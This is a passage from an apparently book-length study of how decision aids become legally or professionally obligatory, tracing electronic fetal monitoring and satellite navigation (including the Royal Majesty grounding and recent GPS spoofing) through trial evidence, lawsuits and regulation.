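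Thacker, an epidemiologist, thought nearly everything favoured the monitor's adoption. Doctors believed that lack of oxygen during birth was a major cause of death and disability. The machine was easy to learn, barely changed how they worked, and replaced a method that depended on the skill and attention of nurses. Professors at leading hospitals promoted it in journals and at meetings. Young obstetricians who had trained with monitors felt uncomfortable without them. Each doctor could also adopt the machine without anyone else's agreement.

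Money also helped monitoring spread. Of 344 hospitals that answered a survey in 1975, 142 charged separately for monitoring, most often $25, and insurers generally paid. The National Institutes of Health gave researchers at the University of Southern California, where Hon had moved, almost $1 million to develop the technique. Corometrics, which made monitors, also paid for research there, and the published papers did not mention this funding.

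Almost nothing slowed the adoption of fetal monitors. Congress did not require makers of medical devices to show that their products were safe and effective until 1976. Even then, "effective" meant that a device did what its maker claimed, so a monitor could pass by recording the heart rate accurately, whether or not babies did better as a result. Reviewers rejected a large randomised trial proposed at the Los Angeles hospital where Hon's group worked, because they thought it unethical to deny monitoring to the comparison group.

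The late arrival of trial evidence explains the monitor's early spread better than its later spread. Teaching hospitals had adopted the monitor before the first trial, but four trials had reported by 1979, when fewer than half of American births were monitored. That share then nearly doubled, so the delay cannot be the whole reason that obstetricians ignored the evidence.

### What the trials found

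The first randomised trial came from Denver in 1976. The obstetrician Albert Haverkamp led it, hoping to convince sceptical doctors and patients that the monitor was useful. His team assigned 483 women with high-risk pregnancies to electronic monitoring or intermittent listening. The babies did equally well in both groups, but 16.5 per cent of the monitored women had caesareans, compared with 6.8 per cent of the others. Defenders of the monitor objected that more of the riskiest patients were in the monitored group.

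Thacker and another government epidemiologist then reviewed the evidence and found substantial risks and uncertain benefits. Critics accused the government of trying to save money and complained that neither reviewer had done a residency in obstetrics, although one had done some obstetrics during a residency in family practice. One defender of monitoring argued in 1979 that the trials were far too small, and that ten non-randomised studies gave compelling evidence that monitoring would halve newborn deaths.

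Those studies mostly compared monitored births with earlier ones. At the University of Southern California, for example, monitoring rose from 18 to 74 per cent of labours between 1970 and 1979, while deaths around the time of birth fell from 18 to 11 per 1,000. But intensive care for newborns, ultrasound and other parts of maternity care were also improving in those years. *Intrapartum Electronic Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Graham, Petersen and colleagues, 2006) points out that the earlier studies credited all the improvement to the monitor.

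Earlier trials had been criticized as too small, so researchers in Dublin ran one with 12,964 women between 1981 and 1983, comparing electronic monitoring with listening to the baby's heartbeat. Fourteen babies died in each group. Seizures were about twice as common among newborns in the listening group, which looked like an advantage for the monitor. But among the surviving children who had had seizures as newborns, three in each group had cerebral palsy at age four.

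In a smaller American trial of very premature babies, by contrast, cerebral palsy developed in 20 per cent of the monitored babies and 8 per cent of those whose hearts nurses had checked by listening. Doctors also took longer to deliver the monitored babies after spotting an abnormal heart-rate pattern, a median of 104 minutes against 60.

The Cochrane Collaboration, which pools medical trials, published its latest combined results in 2017. In the table, a risk ratio of 0.50 means monitoring halved the risk, and 1 means it made no difference.

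| Outcome | Risk ratio, monitoring against listening | 95 per cent confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 | 9 |
| Death around the time of birth | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 | 11 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 | 2 |
| Caesarean | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 | 11 |
| Forceps or vacuum delivery | 1.15 | 1.01 to 1.33 | 10 |

Seizures are rare, so halving them helps few babies. *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the same review that monitoring 667 women prevents one seizure and leads to 15 extra caesareans.

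The result for deaths is less conclusive than critics sometimes suggest. The confidence interval runs from a 41 per cent reduction to a 23 per cent increase. At Dublin's death rate of about 2.2 per 1,000, a trial would need roughly 320,000 women to have a good chance of detecting a reduction of one fifth, and the trials that measured deaths had about 33,500 in total. The monitor may save some lives, but nobody has shown this in a trial.

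Chen and colleagues examined the records of more than 1.7 million American births and found lower death rates in the first days of life among babies who had been monitored. They did not assign women to monitoring at random, though, and because most births were monitored, the unmonitored women were an unusual minority. Some may have had worse care or arrived too late to be monitored. The study is a reason to keep open the question of whether monitoring prevents deaths, but it is weaker evidence than the trials.

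### False alarms for a rare harm

Most of the extra caesareans happen because the harm is so rare. Graham and colleagues describe a 1996 study of 78 Californian children with cerebral palsy, all born at full term, and 300 other children. Of those with cerebral palsy, 27 per cent had repeated late decelerations or reduced variability on their tracings. But only about 0.2 per cent of all babies with these patterns had cerebral palsy.

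If 100 of 100,000 babies born at full term developed cerebral palsy, the patterns would appear in 27 of them. If the patterns also appeared in 10 per cent of the other 99,900 babies, there would be 9,990 false alarms. About one in 370 babies with the patterns would then develop cerebral palsy. Halving the false alarms would raise that to only about one in 186.

Operating on every baby with the pattern would not prevent all 27 cases either. Graham and colleagues report that lack of oxygen during birth causes at most 10 to 20 per cent of cerebral palsy in full-term babies, or 10 to 20 cases here. Even if the monitor detected all of these and every caesarean came in time, doctors would perform 500 to 1,000 caesareans for each case prevented.

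National figures fit this arithmetic. The American caesarean rate rose from 5 per cent before monitoring to almost 25 per cent by the early 2000s, while cerebral palsy in full-term babies stayed at 1 to 2 per 1,000. Doctors perform caesareans for many reasons besides monitor readings. A caesarean carries risks of infection, bleeding and blood clots, and makes later pregnancies more dangerous.

Doctors also disagree about what a tracing shows. In one study, four obstetricians each read 50 tracings twice, two months apart, and all four gave the same reading both times for only 22 per cent. In another, five obstetricians agreed on 29 per cent of 150 tracings.

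### Lawsuits

Thacker argued in 1989 that a doctor who did not use the monitor should not be liable. The patient's lawyer would have to show that the monitor gave accurate information, that this information helped with diagnosis, that an effective treatment existed, and that monitoring was safer and more effective than listening to the fetal heart. Experts disagreed on these points. The law also generally protected a doctor who followed a respectable minority of the profession, even where custom favoured the monitor. A doctor might even face more legal risk by using the monitor, if it led to a needless caesarean that injured the mother.

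He also explained that this argument gave doctors little comfort because a jury that sees a severely disabled child wants to help the family and may find fault with the doctor regardless of the evidence.

In 1981 a federal jury in Oklahoma City ordered an obstetrician to pay $2 million, then the largest malpractice verdict in the state's history. He had seen meconium (the baby's first stool, a possible sign of distress) in the fluid around the baby, but kept listening to the heartbeat at intervals instead of using a monitor. The child had brain damage. The family's lawyer predicted that the verdict might persuade hospitals to use monitors more often.

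A hospital could also lose a lawsuit for not acting on a monitor's tracing. John Edwards, a lawyer who later ran for president, represented a girl born feet first in 1979 who developed cerebral palsy. The obstetrician settled for $1.5 million in 1985 for not having performed a caesarean. Edwards then argued that the tracing had shown the hospital's staff for hours that she was in trouble, and told the jury that by half past five she had been saying "I need out". The jury awarded $6.5 million.

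An ACOG survey of about 2,000 members in 1987 found that brain damage was the main allegation in 31 per cent of obstetric claims and that monitoring featured in 46 per cent. Most claims ended in settlements, so courts rarely ruled on whether the doctor had needed to use the monitor. Awards have since grown. Schifrin discusses a recent $50 million award that depended on a disputed tracing.

As with ankle X-rays, doing too much is legally safer for the doctor than doing too little. A mother who has had a needless caesarean can hardly prove that her baby would have been healthy without it, but one whose baby is injured can ask why the doctor did not operate sooner. De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, report that obstetricians commonly say the only caesarean they will be sued over is one they did not do. Their earlier legal research found that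 American courts usually sided with common practice when it conflicted with the best evidence, and that doctors who had followed their professional association's advice often lost. Each doctor who uses the monitor for fear of being sued therefore strengthens the custom and makes it riskier for others to stop.

*Professionals' views of fetal monitoring during labour* (Smith, Begley and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 11 studies of midwives, nurses and doctors, most of them in Britain and Ireland. Many staff valued the tracing as proof that the baby had been well while in their care. One midwife said that when staff listen to the heartbeat instead, "it's your word against theirs". A broader review, *Defensive healthcare practice*, found that in most of medicine doctors seemed to order extra tests more from fear of missing something than from fear of a lawsuit, but that fetal monitoring was clearly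 linked to litigation.

These studies show what staff believe, but nobody has measured how much monitoring would fall if the threat of lawsuits disappeared. Thacker thought lawsuits had played a minor part in the monitor's original spread and a larger part in keeping it in use. The dates fit this, because nearly every teaching hospital had monitors before the Oklahoma verdict. The obstetricians De Vries and colleagues interviewed also said that fear of lawsuits was real but came second to fear of a baby's death. One had cared for a mother whose baby died after intermittent monitoring, and she thought colleagues who favoured listening sometimes dismissed such rare cases.

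A tracing also doesn't reliably protect a doctor in court, because each side can hire an expert to read it differently. One obstetrician described a study in which experts approved of how colleagues had handled some labours, then criticised the same decisions months later when the researchers changed the outcome to a bad one. A tracing is as likely to hurt a doctor's defence as to help it, according to *Ob-Gyns Do Too Much Fetal Monitoring*, an opinion article in Scientific American.

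### The case for monitoring

Barry Schifrin, an obstetrician who has worked on fetal monitoring for decades and has testified in malpractice cases, blames how doctors use the monitor. He argues that the three categories lump together babies in very different conditions and encourage staff to wait until a baby is in serious trouble before rescuing it. He wants staff to compare each baby's tracing with its own earlier pattern and act early by easing the contractions or changing how the mother pushes. He thinks the vague advice on Category II protects doctors from lawsuits better than it protects babies. He also notes that official reviews and courts have repeatedly attributed preventable injuries to poor responses to tracings.

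A related objection is that the trials tested the monitor badly. Only one had agreed rules for interpreting an abnormal tracing or responding to it, so doctors may have wasted useful warnings by handling them inconsistently. This criticism is fair, and it could explain why monitoring prevented seizures but had no clear effect on deaths. Better definitions have not solved the problem so far. Graham's team applied the standard definitions of the 1990s to the tracings of premature babies, and three specialists who did not know the outcomes could not pick out the babies with brain injury.

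Sartwelle and Johnston (2018), in *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, reply that after half a century the monitor's advocates still have no scientific evidence for using it in most labours or in courtrooms. Sartwelle is a lawyer, and their article is as much a polemic as a review. The trials support their view of routine use in healthy women, but the evidence on high-risk labours is limited, and no trial has compared either method with no monitoring at all.

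Schifrin's proposal may be right, but it needs a trial of its own. A method that works only when experts apply it would also be a poor basis for a duty on every doctor.

### Why listening did not return

Doctors had official permission to go back to intermittent listening as early as 1979, when a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health found it acceptable in all pregnancies. In April 1988 an ACOG committee recommended that the college accept it even in high-risk ones. The 2025 guideline is narrower. It permits intermittent listening for women at low risk who are not receiving oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions, as long as the patient and doctor discuss it and the hospital's rules allow it. The guideline also says that it is not a statement of the standard of care, so it offers limited protection to a doctor who relies on it in court.

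Listening also takes more staff. A nurse has to be at the bedside at least every 15 to 30 minutes in active labour and every 5 to 15 minutes while the mother is pushing. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which staff completed the listening schedule in only 3 per cent of cases. With electronic monitoring, one nurse can watch several tracings on a screen at the central desk. In two surveys covered by Smith and colleagues, 72 per cent of English midwives and 54 per cent of American nurses said colleagues were more likely to choose the monitor when staff were short.

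In 2018 and 2019, De Vries and colleagues spent 121 hours watching staff in a large American teaching hospital. The hospital's policy supported intermittent listening for healthy women, but most of them got the electronic monitor. Staff began with a short recording on admission and often left the machine running. About 40 doctors shared the low-risk patients with some 200 nurses, and a doctor who barely knew a nurse found it easier to trust a tracing than her report of what she had heard. One medical student, five weeks into his placement, did not know what intermittent monitoring was. An obstetrician recalled that her training had not covered it.

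The loss of skill may be the hardest part to undo, because a hospital that wants to change has few people who can teach the old method. Changing a computer setting did help at one hospital, where the electronic records had ordered continuous monitoring for every woman on admission. A committee of midwives, nurses and doctors changed the default to intermittent listening and required anyone who chose the monitor to enter a risk factor. More eligible women then had intermittent listening. The Canadian hospitals that asked doctors to justify head scans got no such result, perhaps because doctors there could ignore the form.

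Britain has gone further, at least in its national guidance. For healthy women with uncomplicated pregnancies, it recommends listening to the baby's heartbeat for a full minute after a contraction, every 15 minutes at first and every 5 minutes during pushing. For *Facilitators and barriers to the practice of intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring*, MacLellan, Ade and colleagues (2026) observed 11 maternity units in England and Wales for 313 hours during 2024 and saw midwives use listening in only 13 labours. It was largely absent from the units run by obstetricians, and one experienced midwife called it a "lost art". Managers often moved midwives out of the midwife-led units, where listening was normal, to fill gaps elsewhere. HCN's *The ‘Worst Test in Medicine’*, a short news summary, therefore overstates the change in Britain when it reports that Canada and the United Kingdom have abandoned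 routine monitoring in healthy pregnancies.

Midwives in these units also said that the tracing felt easier to defend if something went wrong, and official inquiries into avoidable harm had criticised how some midwives listened and kept records. A guideline that recommends listening does not remove the fear of blame. Midwives were most likely to keep listening where senior staff supported it, for instance when an experienced midwife was always on shift or a consultant obstetrician regularly asked why a healthy woman was on a monitor.

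### Computer interpretation

The INFANT trial, run at 24 maternity units in Britain and Ireland, tested whether software could help staff read tracings better. All the women had continuous monitoring, and for half of them software analysed the tracing and alerted staff to worrying patterns. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, found poor outcomes in 172 babies in the software group and 171 in the other, or 0.7 per cent of each. They also found no significant difference in the children's development at two years.

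Reviewers then looked at babies who had a poor outcome and too much acid in their blood at birth. They thought better care had been possible in 40 per cent of these cases with the software and 36 per cent without it. ACOG interprets this to mean that pointing out problems may not be enough to improve outcomes. Staff have to respond correctly, and the response may matter more than the warning. The trial compared two ways of reading a tracing, so it does not show whether women should be on a monitor.

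Some of the monitor's defenders dispute the usual reading of INFANT. Frasch, Evans and Steer (2026) agree in *Artificial intelligence and the future of fetal heart rate monitoring* that obsession with isolated heart rate patterns has driven up caesareans without reducing cerebral palsy, but they still see a future for computer analysis. Steer was an INFANT investigator.

Newer AI systems have yet to do better. ACOG, the main American professional body for obstetricians, describes one that detected 79 per cent of babies with dangerously acidic blood and correctly cleared 78 per cent of the rest. If 10 babies in every 1,000 have the condition (an assumed figure), the system would find 8, miss 2 and raise 218 false alarms. In a pooled analysis covering more than 55,000 patients, using AI to interpret tracings did not change how many babies were born with acidic blood. In October 2025 ACOG made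 a strong recommendation, based on moderate-quality evidence, against "primary reliance" on computerised approaches for interpreting and managing the fetal heart rate in labour. Doctors may still use such software as a supplement, but ACOG does not expect them to follow it.

Two other additions to the monitor, one that measures the oxygen in the baby's blood and one that analyses the electrical signal of its heart, also failed to improve outcomes in large American trials, of 5,341 and 11,108 women respectively. ACOG advises against routine use of either. Graham and colleagues contrast this caution with the original monitor, which doctors adopted before anyone had run a trial. An obstetrician who does without the original monitor still goes against the practice of most of her colleagues.

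### The five dates

| | Electronic fetal monitoring in the United States |
|---|---|
| First use | Late 1960s (first recording in 1957) |
| First controlled evidence | 1976, showing no benefit |
| Majority use | Early 1980s |
| Expected use | 1981 |
| Penalised refusal | 1981 |

The date when doctors were first expected to use the monitor is the least certain. By 1976 most doctors in one survey already wanted monitoring in every labour, but official bodies still accepted listening to the fetal heart instead. The Oklahoma verdict is therefore the first clear sign that an outside body treated the monitor as the normal standard. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and earlier cases may have ended in private settlements. The verdict came about 12 years after 1969, when the monitor was coming into wide use, and 24 years after Hon's first recording.

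Professional guidance weakened the case for routine monitoring within a few years of the Oklahoma verdict, but the share of births with monitoring kept rising, and practice has not reversed since. In 2025 a New York Times investigation called the monitor "the worst test in medicine". Jennifer Lincoln, an obstetrician quoted in MDLinx's *The 'worst test in medicine'*, said her profession was "stuck with it" and blamed lawsuits.

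## Satellite navigation on ships, aircraft and roads, 1983 to 2026

Ships' officers risked losing skills when they began to navigate by satellite, much as staff on many maternity wards lost the skill of listening to a baby's heart once they had monitors. Regulators made satellite receivers practically compulsory on ships but still treated relying on the receiver alone as a fault. The rule for aircraft came later and was narrower, and drivers have no general duty to use satellite navigation.

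The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a satellite system run by the American military. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of GPS once it was ready. It reached full service in 1995, but until May 2000 the government deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so positions were accurate only to about 100 metres. Russia, China and the European Union have since built similar systems.

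### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a receiver can convert the delay of a signal into a distance. With a perfect clock, it could work out its position from three satellites. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses at least four satellites and solves one equation for each:

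measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The four unknowns are latitude, longitude, height and the clock error. The clock error adds the same amount to every distance, so normally only one position fits all four measurements.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, as The Independent's *How GPS spoofing is creating chaos in the Middle East* explains, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns the signals in noise so that the receiver can no longer calculate a position, and the user usually finds out. Spoofing sends imitation satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, says in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna. False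 delays in the signals make the receiver calculate a wrong position, while the screen looks normal.

### The carriage rules at sea

Before GPS, ships' officers out of sight of land found their position by measuring the height of the sun and stars with a sextant. Near some coasts they could also use Loran-C, which calculated position from the timing of radio signals sent from land.

In 2000 the IMO rewrote the navigation chapter of the SOLAS convention. From 1 July 2002 ships had to carry a receiver for a satellite or land-based radio system, or some other automatic means of finding their position, that would work throughout the voyage. Existing ships had until their first survey after that date to comply. The rule did not require satellite navigation, but no land-based system covered the oceans.

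According to Marine Link's *New Requirements for Carrying Navigation Equipment* (2002), the US Coast Guard barred American ships from international voyages until they complied with the new rules, and encouraged port inspectors to act against foreign ships that did not comply.

The same chapter required most larger ships to fit an automatic identification system (AIS) (Steamship Mutual, 2001). AIS broadcasts a ship's identity and position to other ships and to the shore, and it normally takes the position from GPS.

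Electronic charts, which plot the ship's satellite position on a screen, came next. IMO's *Electronic Nautical Charts (ENC) and Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* explains that the organisation accepted them in place of paper charts in 2000 and voted in 2009 to make them compulsory. New passenger ships and tankers needed them from July 2012. *MIN 390*, a British government notice, gives the deadlines for existing ships, from 2014 for passenger ships to 2018 for cargo ships of 10,000 to 20,000 tons. A ship with electronic charts must also carry a backup.

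All these rules require having the equipment. The international watchkeeping code separately requires officers near the coast to fix the ship's position often, and by more than one method whenever circumstances allow. An officer who relies only on GPS when he could also take a bearing on a lighthouse breaks that rule, even if the GPS position is correct.

### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a sandbank east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers thought they were about 17 nautical miles away, in the shipping lanes to Boston. The grounding injured nobody, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage from testimony, charts and the ship's automatic log.

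The ship left Bermuda at about noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it "perfect", and he set the autopilot to follow a programmed track and use GPS to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose from its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it, and crew members had painted over it at least twice. The investigators could not determine what had loosened it.

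Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This method does not account for sideways drift. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot, or 17 miles over 33 hours.

The receiver chirped for one second as a warning, then showed "SOL" (no valid satellite position) and "DR" (dead reckoning) on a small screen for the rest of the voyage. But the screen was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected the receiver's external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, had not programmed it to check for that mark because its designers expected a failed receiver to send blank or frozen positions. The autopilot therefore treated the dead-reckoning estimates as satellite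 positions.

The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own calculation. But both calculations now used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed until the ship reached the sandbank. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS. Neither check could have found the error, because neither used independent data.

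The ship had a working Loran-C set, which showed the correct position after the grounding. The second officer regarded it as a backup and did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at five and six o'clock on the evening of the grounding and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, since at a steady drift the ship would have been about 14 miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

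They also missed several clues outside the ship. At about 6.45 p.m. the chief officer saw an object on radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at 8 p.m. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket that were normally too far away to be seen from the lanes. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. When the master asked whether he had seen the next buoy, he said yes. He had not seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead. The ship struck the bottom at 10.25 p.m. The depth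 alarm might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes earlier, but someone had left it on the harbour setting of zero.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act on the clues, the cruise line's poor training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. Majesty Cruise Line let the second officer go. The NTSB does not decide legal liability, but its findings show what a professional body expected of an officer with a GPS receiver. The NTSB wrote that good seamanship means avoiding "exclusive reliance on any one source of position information".

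The officers had reason to trust GPS, which had worked well on the ship for more than three years. Earlier failures had usually set off the loud autopilot alarm, so the crew had learned to take silence to mean all was well. This excuses them for missing two small words in another room, but hardly excuses the second officer for ignoring the lights and the water ahead.

Hand's formula supports the NTSB's rule in this case. Checking the Loran-C set would have taken a minute or so each hour, and the loss was $7 million. The rule also applies beyond satellite navigation. When the cruise ship Monarch of the Seas hit a reef off St Maarten in 1998, investigators criticised the crew for fixing the ship's position from a single buoy, according to Professional Mariner's *Crew of cruise ship that hit reef faulted*. The buoy had been moved, and nobody had updated the charts.

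### Automation bias

The NTSB explained the officers' behaviour by citing the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice even though better evidence is available. The Royal Majesty's officers missed the failed antenna, and the second officer then kept to the displayed track despite what the lookouts saw.

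In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and a colleague gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. It was usually right, but it sometimes failed to report an event. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments were correct. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than ships' officers, but professional pilots made similar errors in an earlier simulator study.

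Automation bias makes the rule against relying on a single aid hard to obey. The better the aid, the less often a check finds an error, and the less people check. Even so, GPS may have made ships safer, since an officer with GPS and poor habits may have fewer accidents than a careful one with a sextant under cloud. No study seems to have compared accident rates on similar ships with and without GPS.

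### Aircraft

Pilots flying on instruments already navigated by radio beacons on the ground. In 1993 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, let them use approved GPS receivers as a supplement. The aircraft still had to carry working equipment for the beacons, partly because a faulty satellite could mislead pilots for some time before anyone noticed.

In July 2003 the FAA started a service that monitors GPS from ground stations and sends corrections and warnings to aircraft within seconds. An aircraft with a receiver built for this service no longer needed other navigation equipment. Satellite navigation on aircraft went from a supplement to a sufficient means of navigation in ten years, but the FAA did not require pilots to use it.

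Since 1 January 2020, an FAA rule issued in May 2010 has required aircraft in most of the busiest American airspace to broadcast their position. The rule's accuracy standard in practice requires a satellite receiver. A pilot without the equipment must stay out of that airspace or get permission for the flight. Controllers and other pilots use the broadcasts to see the aircraft, so pilots must have the device and keep it transmitting. They have a duty to follow a device's instructions only in other cases, such as collision alerts.

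Some evidence of a safety benefit came from Alaska, where the FAA began fitting small commercial aircraft with GPS, moving maps and position broadcasts around 2000. Over the next few years, the equipped aircraft had an accident rate about 47 per cent lower than other aircraft in the same region. The FAA did not choose the aircraft at random, and the effect of GPS cannot be separated from that of the other equipment.

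The FAA has closed many of its old beacons but has kept enough for an aircraft that loses GPS to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. In April 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month because interference had made GPS unreliable and the airport had no similar backup for landing in poor visibility.

### Roads

Car makers offered satellite navigation from 1990, and smartphones later made it nearly free. By late 2015, according to the Pew Research Center, about two-thirds of American adults had a smartphone and 90 per cent of those owners used it for directions or other information about places, so most adults were using satellite navigation.

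No general law has required drivers to have satellite navigation. Drivers who get lost mostly waste their own time, and buyers and inspectors have little reason to insist on the equipment. The closest thing to an obligation may be the British driving test. Since December 2017 most candidates have had to follow directions from a satnav for part of the test, but examiners do not mark them down for taking a wrong turn safely.

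Courts have not been sympathetic to drivers who blame their satnav. In 2009 magistrates in West Yorkshire convicted Robert Jones of driving without due care after his BMW stopped at the edge of a steep drop near Todmorden. He said his satnav had kept showing the footpath he was on as a road. The court's view was that a driver had to believe what he could see through the windscreen.

Suing the supplier is also difficult. Lauren Rosenberg followed walking directions from Google Maps onto a Utah highway, where a car hit her. In 2011 a judge dismissed her claim against Google, ruling that it owed her no legal duty. Philip Paxson's family sued Google in 2023, after he drove off a collapsed bridge in North Carolina while following its directions. Their claim was stronger because they alleged that people had told Google about the bridge long before.

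These are only a few publicised cases, but they all concern people who followed the device. No court seems to have held a driver negligent for navigating without one.

### Interference since 2024

Armed forces jam and spoof satellite signals to protect themselves from drones and missiles, which also affects civilian ships and aircraft nearby. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, measured how common this was at sea between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They took the AIS tracks of more than 367,000 vessels and flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and jumps of more than five kilometres from the expected course. They then looked for places where many ships had these errors at once, which excluded cases where a single ship had a broken transmitter or a captain was hiding his position. They found 31 areas with persistent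 errors, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing.

In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after spoofing and remained stuck for more than five weeks. The researchers had found the same pattern there in data from January. In June the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the United Arab Emirates, in an area of intense interference, according to gCaptain. The Emirati energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships. Both accounts may be true, since interference makes misjudgment more likely.

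The war between Iran, Israel and the United States made interference with satellite navigation much worse in 2026. Couronne and Malsang (2026) reported for AFP that about 1,000 ships in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman had lost their positions, some briefly and some continuously. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes ships that appeared to be at airports and on top of a nuclear power plant. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz in November.

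Compulsory equipment helped to spread the errors. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* explains that AIS rebroadcasts a ship's false position, which then appears on other ships' electronic charts. A captain who finds his own position correctly by radar and landmarks may therefore still see ships on his chart where there are none.

Interference also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an episode on 29 January 2026 involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach.

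### Older skills and land-based backups

Regulators and insurers have responded by insisting more firmly on independent checks, and the carriage rules remain in force. Forbes-Gearey, of the ship insurer West, advised crews in 2025 to compare GPS with radar and visual bearings. In October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told shipowners and ports not to depend entirely on GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), written for ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz, repeats that the master has overriding authority.

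The US Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation requirement in the late 1990s and brought the subject back in 2015–16, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS. Harding reports that merchant shipping companies were retraining their crews in traditional methods in November 2026. A sextant cannot be jammed, but it needs a clear sky and is accurate only to a mile or so. That is enough in mid-ocean but little help in the Strait of Hormuz, where radar and visual bearings matter more.

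Governments are also reconsidering systems they shut down. The United States switched off Loran-C, which could have saved the Royal Majesty, in 2010, and most of Europe followed within a few years. Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) reports that versions of Loran still run in China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Russia, and that Britain is leading the Western revival with a more precise version called eLoran. eLoran signals are much harder to jam than satellite signals because they are far stronger.

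Britain wants the IMO to approve eLoran as a source of positions for ships' navigation systems, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for such backups. The British government has also commissioned a standard for resilient positioning and timing. In November 2026 it asked industry about alternatives to satellites (RNTF's *RFI*, 2026). Canada has a proposal for eLoran but no working system.

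Insurers may get ships to carry a second source of position sooner than regulators do. RNTF's *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026) reports that DNK, a Norwegian war-risk insurer, offers a discount to ships that supplement GPS with positions from the Iridium satellites. DNK was the only insurer the foundation knew of that had acted. If others follow, and a second source becomes a condition of cover, ships will in effect have to carry two independent aids.

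### The five dates

| | Ships | Aircraft in the United States | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Late 1980s | 1993, for flight on instruments | 1990 |
| First controlled evidence | None known | Early 2000s, in Alaska | Uncertain |
| Majority use | Uncertain, by the early 2000s at the latest | Uncertain | About 2015 |
| Expected use | 2000 | 2010 | Not yet |
| Penalised refusal | 2002 | 2020 | None known |

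About 15 years passed between the first use of satellite navigation on ships and penalties for refusing it, or seven if the count starts in 1995, when GPS reached full service. Electronic charts became compulsory on the first ships 12 years after the IMO accepted them, and on the last group of existing ships six years after that.

The aircraft dates mix two uses. Pilots began navigating by GPS in 1993, but the penalty that began in 2020 is for failing to broadcast a position. If we count only a requirement to navigate by satellite, American aviation is a censored case after 33 years. Roads are censored after 36 years, even though most drivers now use satellite navigation.

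## Pulse oximeters, collision alerts and sentencing guidelines, 1981 to 2005

Masters of chartered ships lost the freedom to ignore routing advice 36 years after the US Navy began giving it, and doctors can still ignore the Ottawa ankle rules. Three other decision aids became obligatory much faster. American anaesthetists had to use pulse oximeters within about eight years of the first sales, American airliners had to carry collision alerts within about six years of the first airline trials, and federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines from the day they took effect. These cases are not a random sample either, so they show that an aid can become obligatory quickly, but not how often this happens.

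### Pulse oximeters

A patient under general anaesthesia often cannot breathe unaided. If the breathing tube slips or the oxygen supply fails, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. Anaesthetists used to watch for a lack of oxygen mainly by looking at the patient's skin and lips, which are slow to turn blue.

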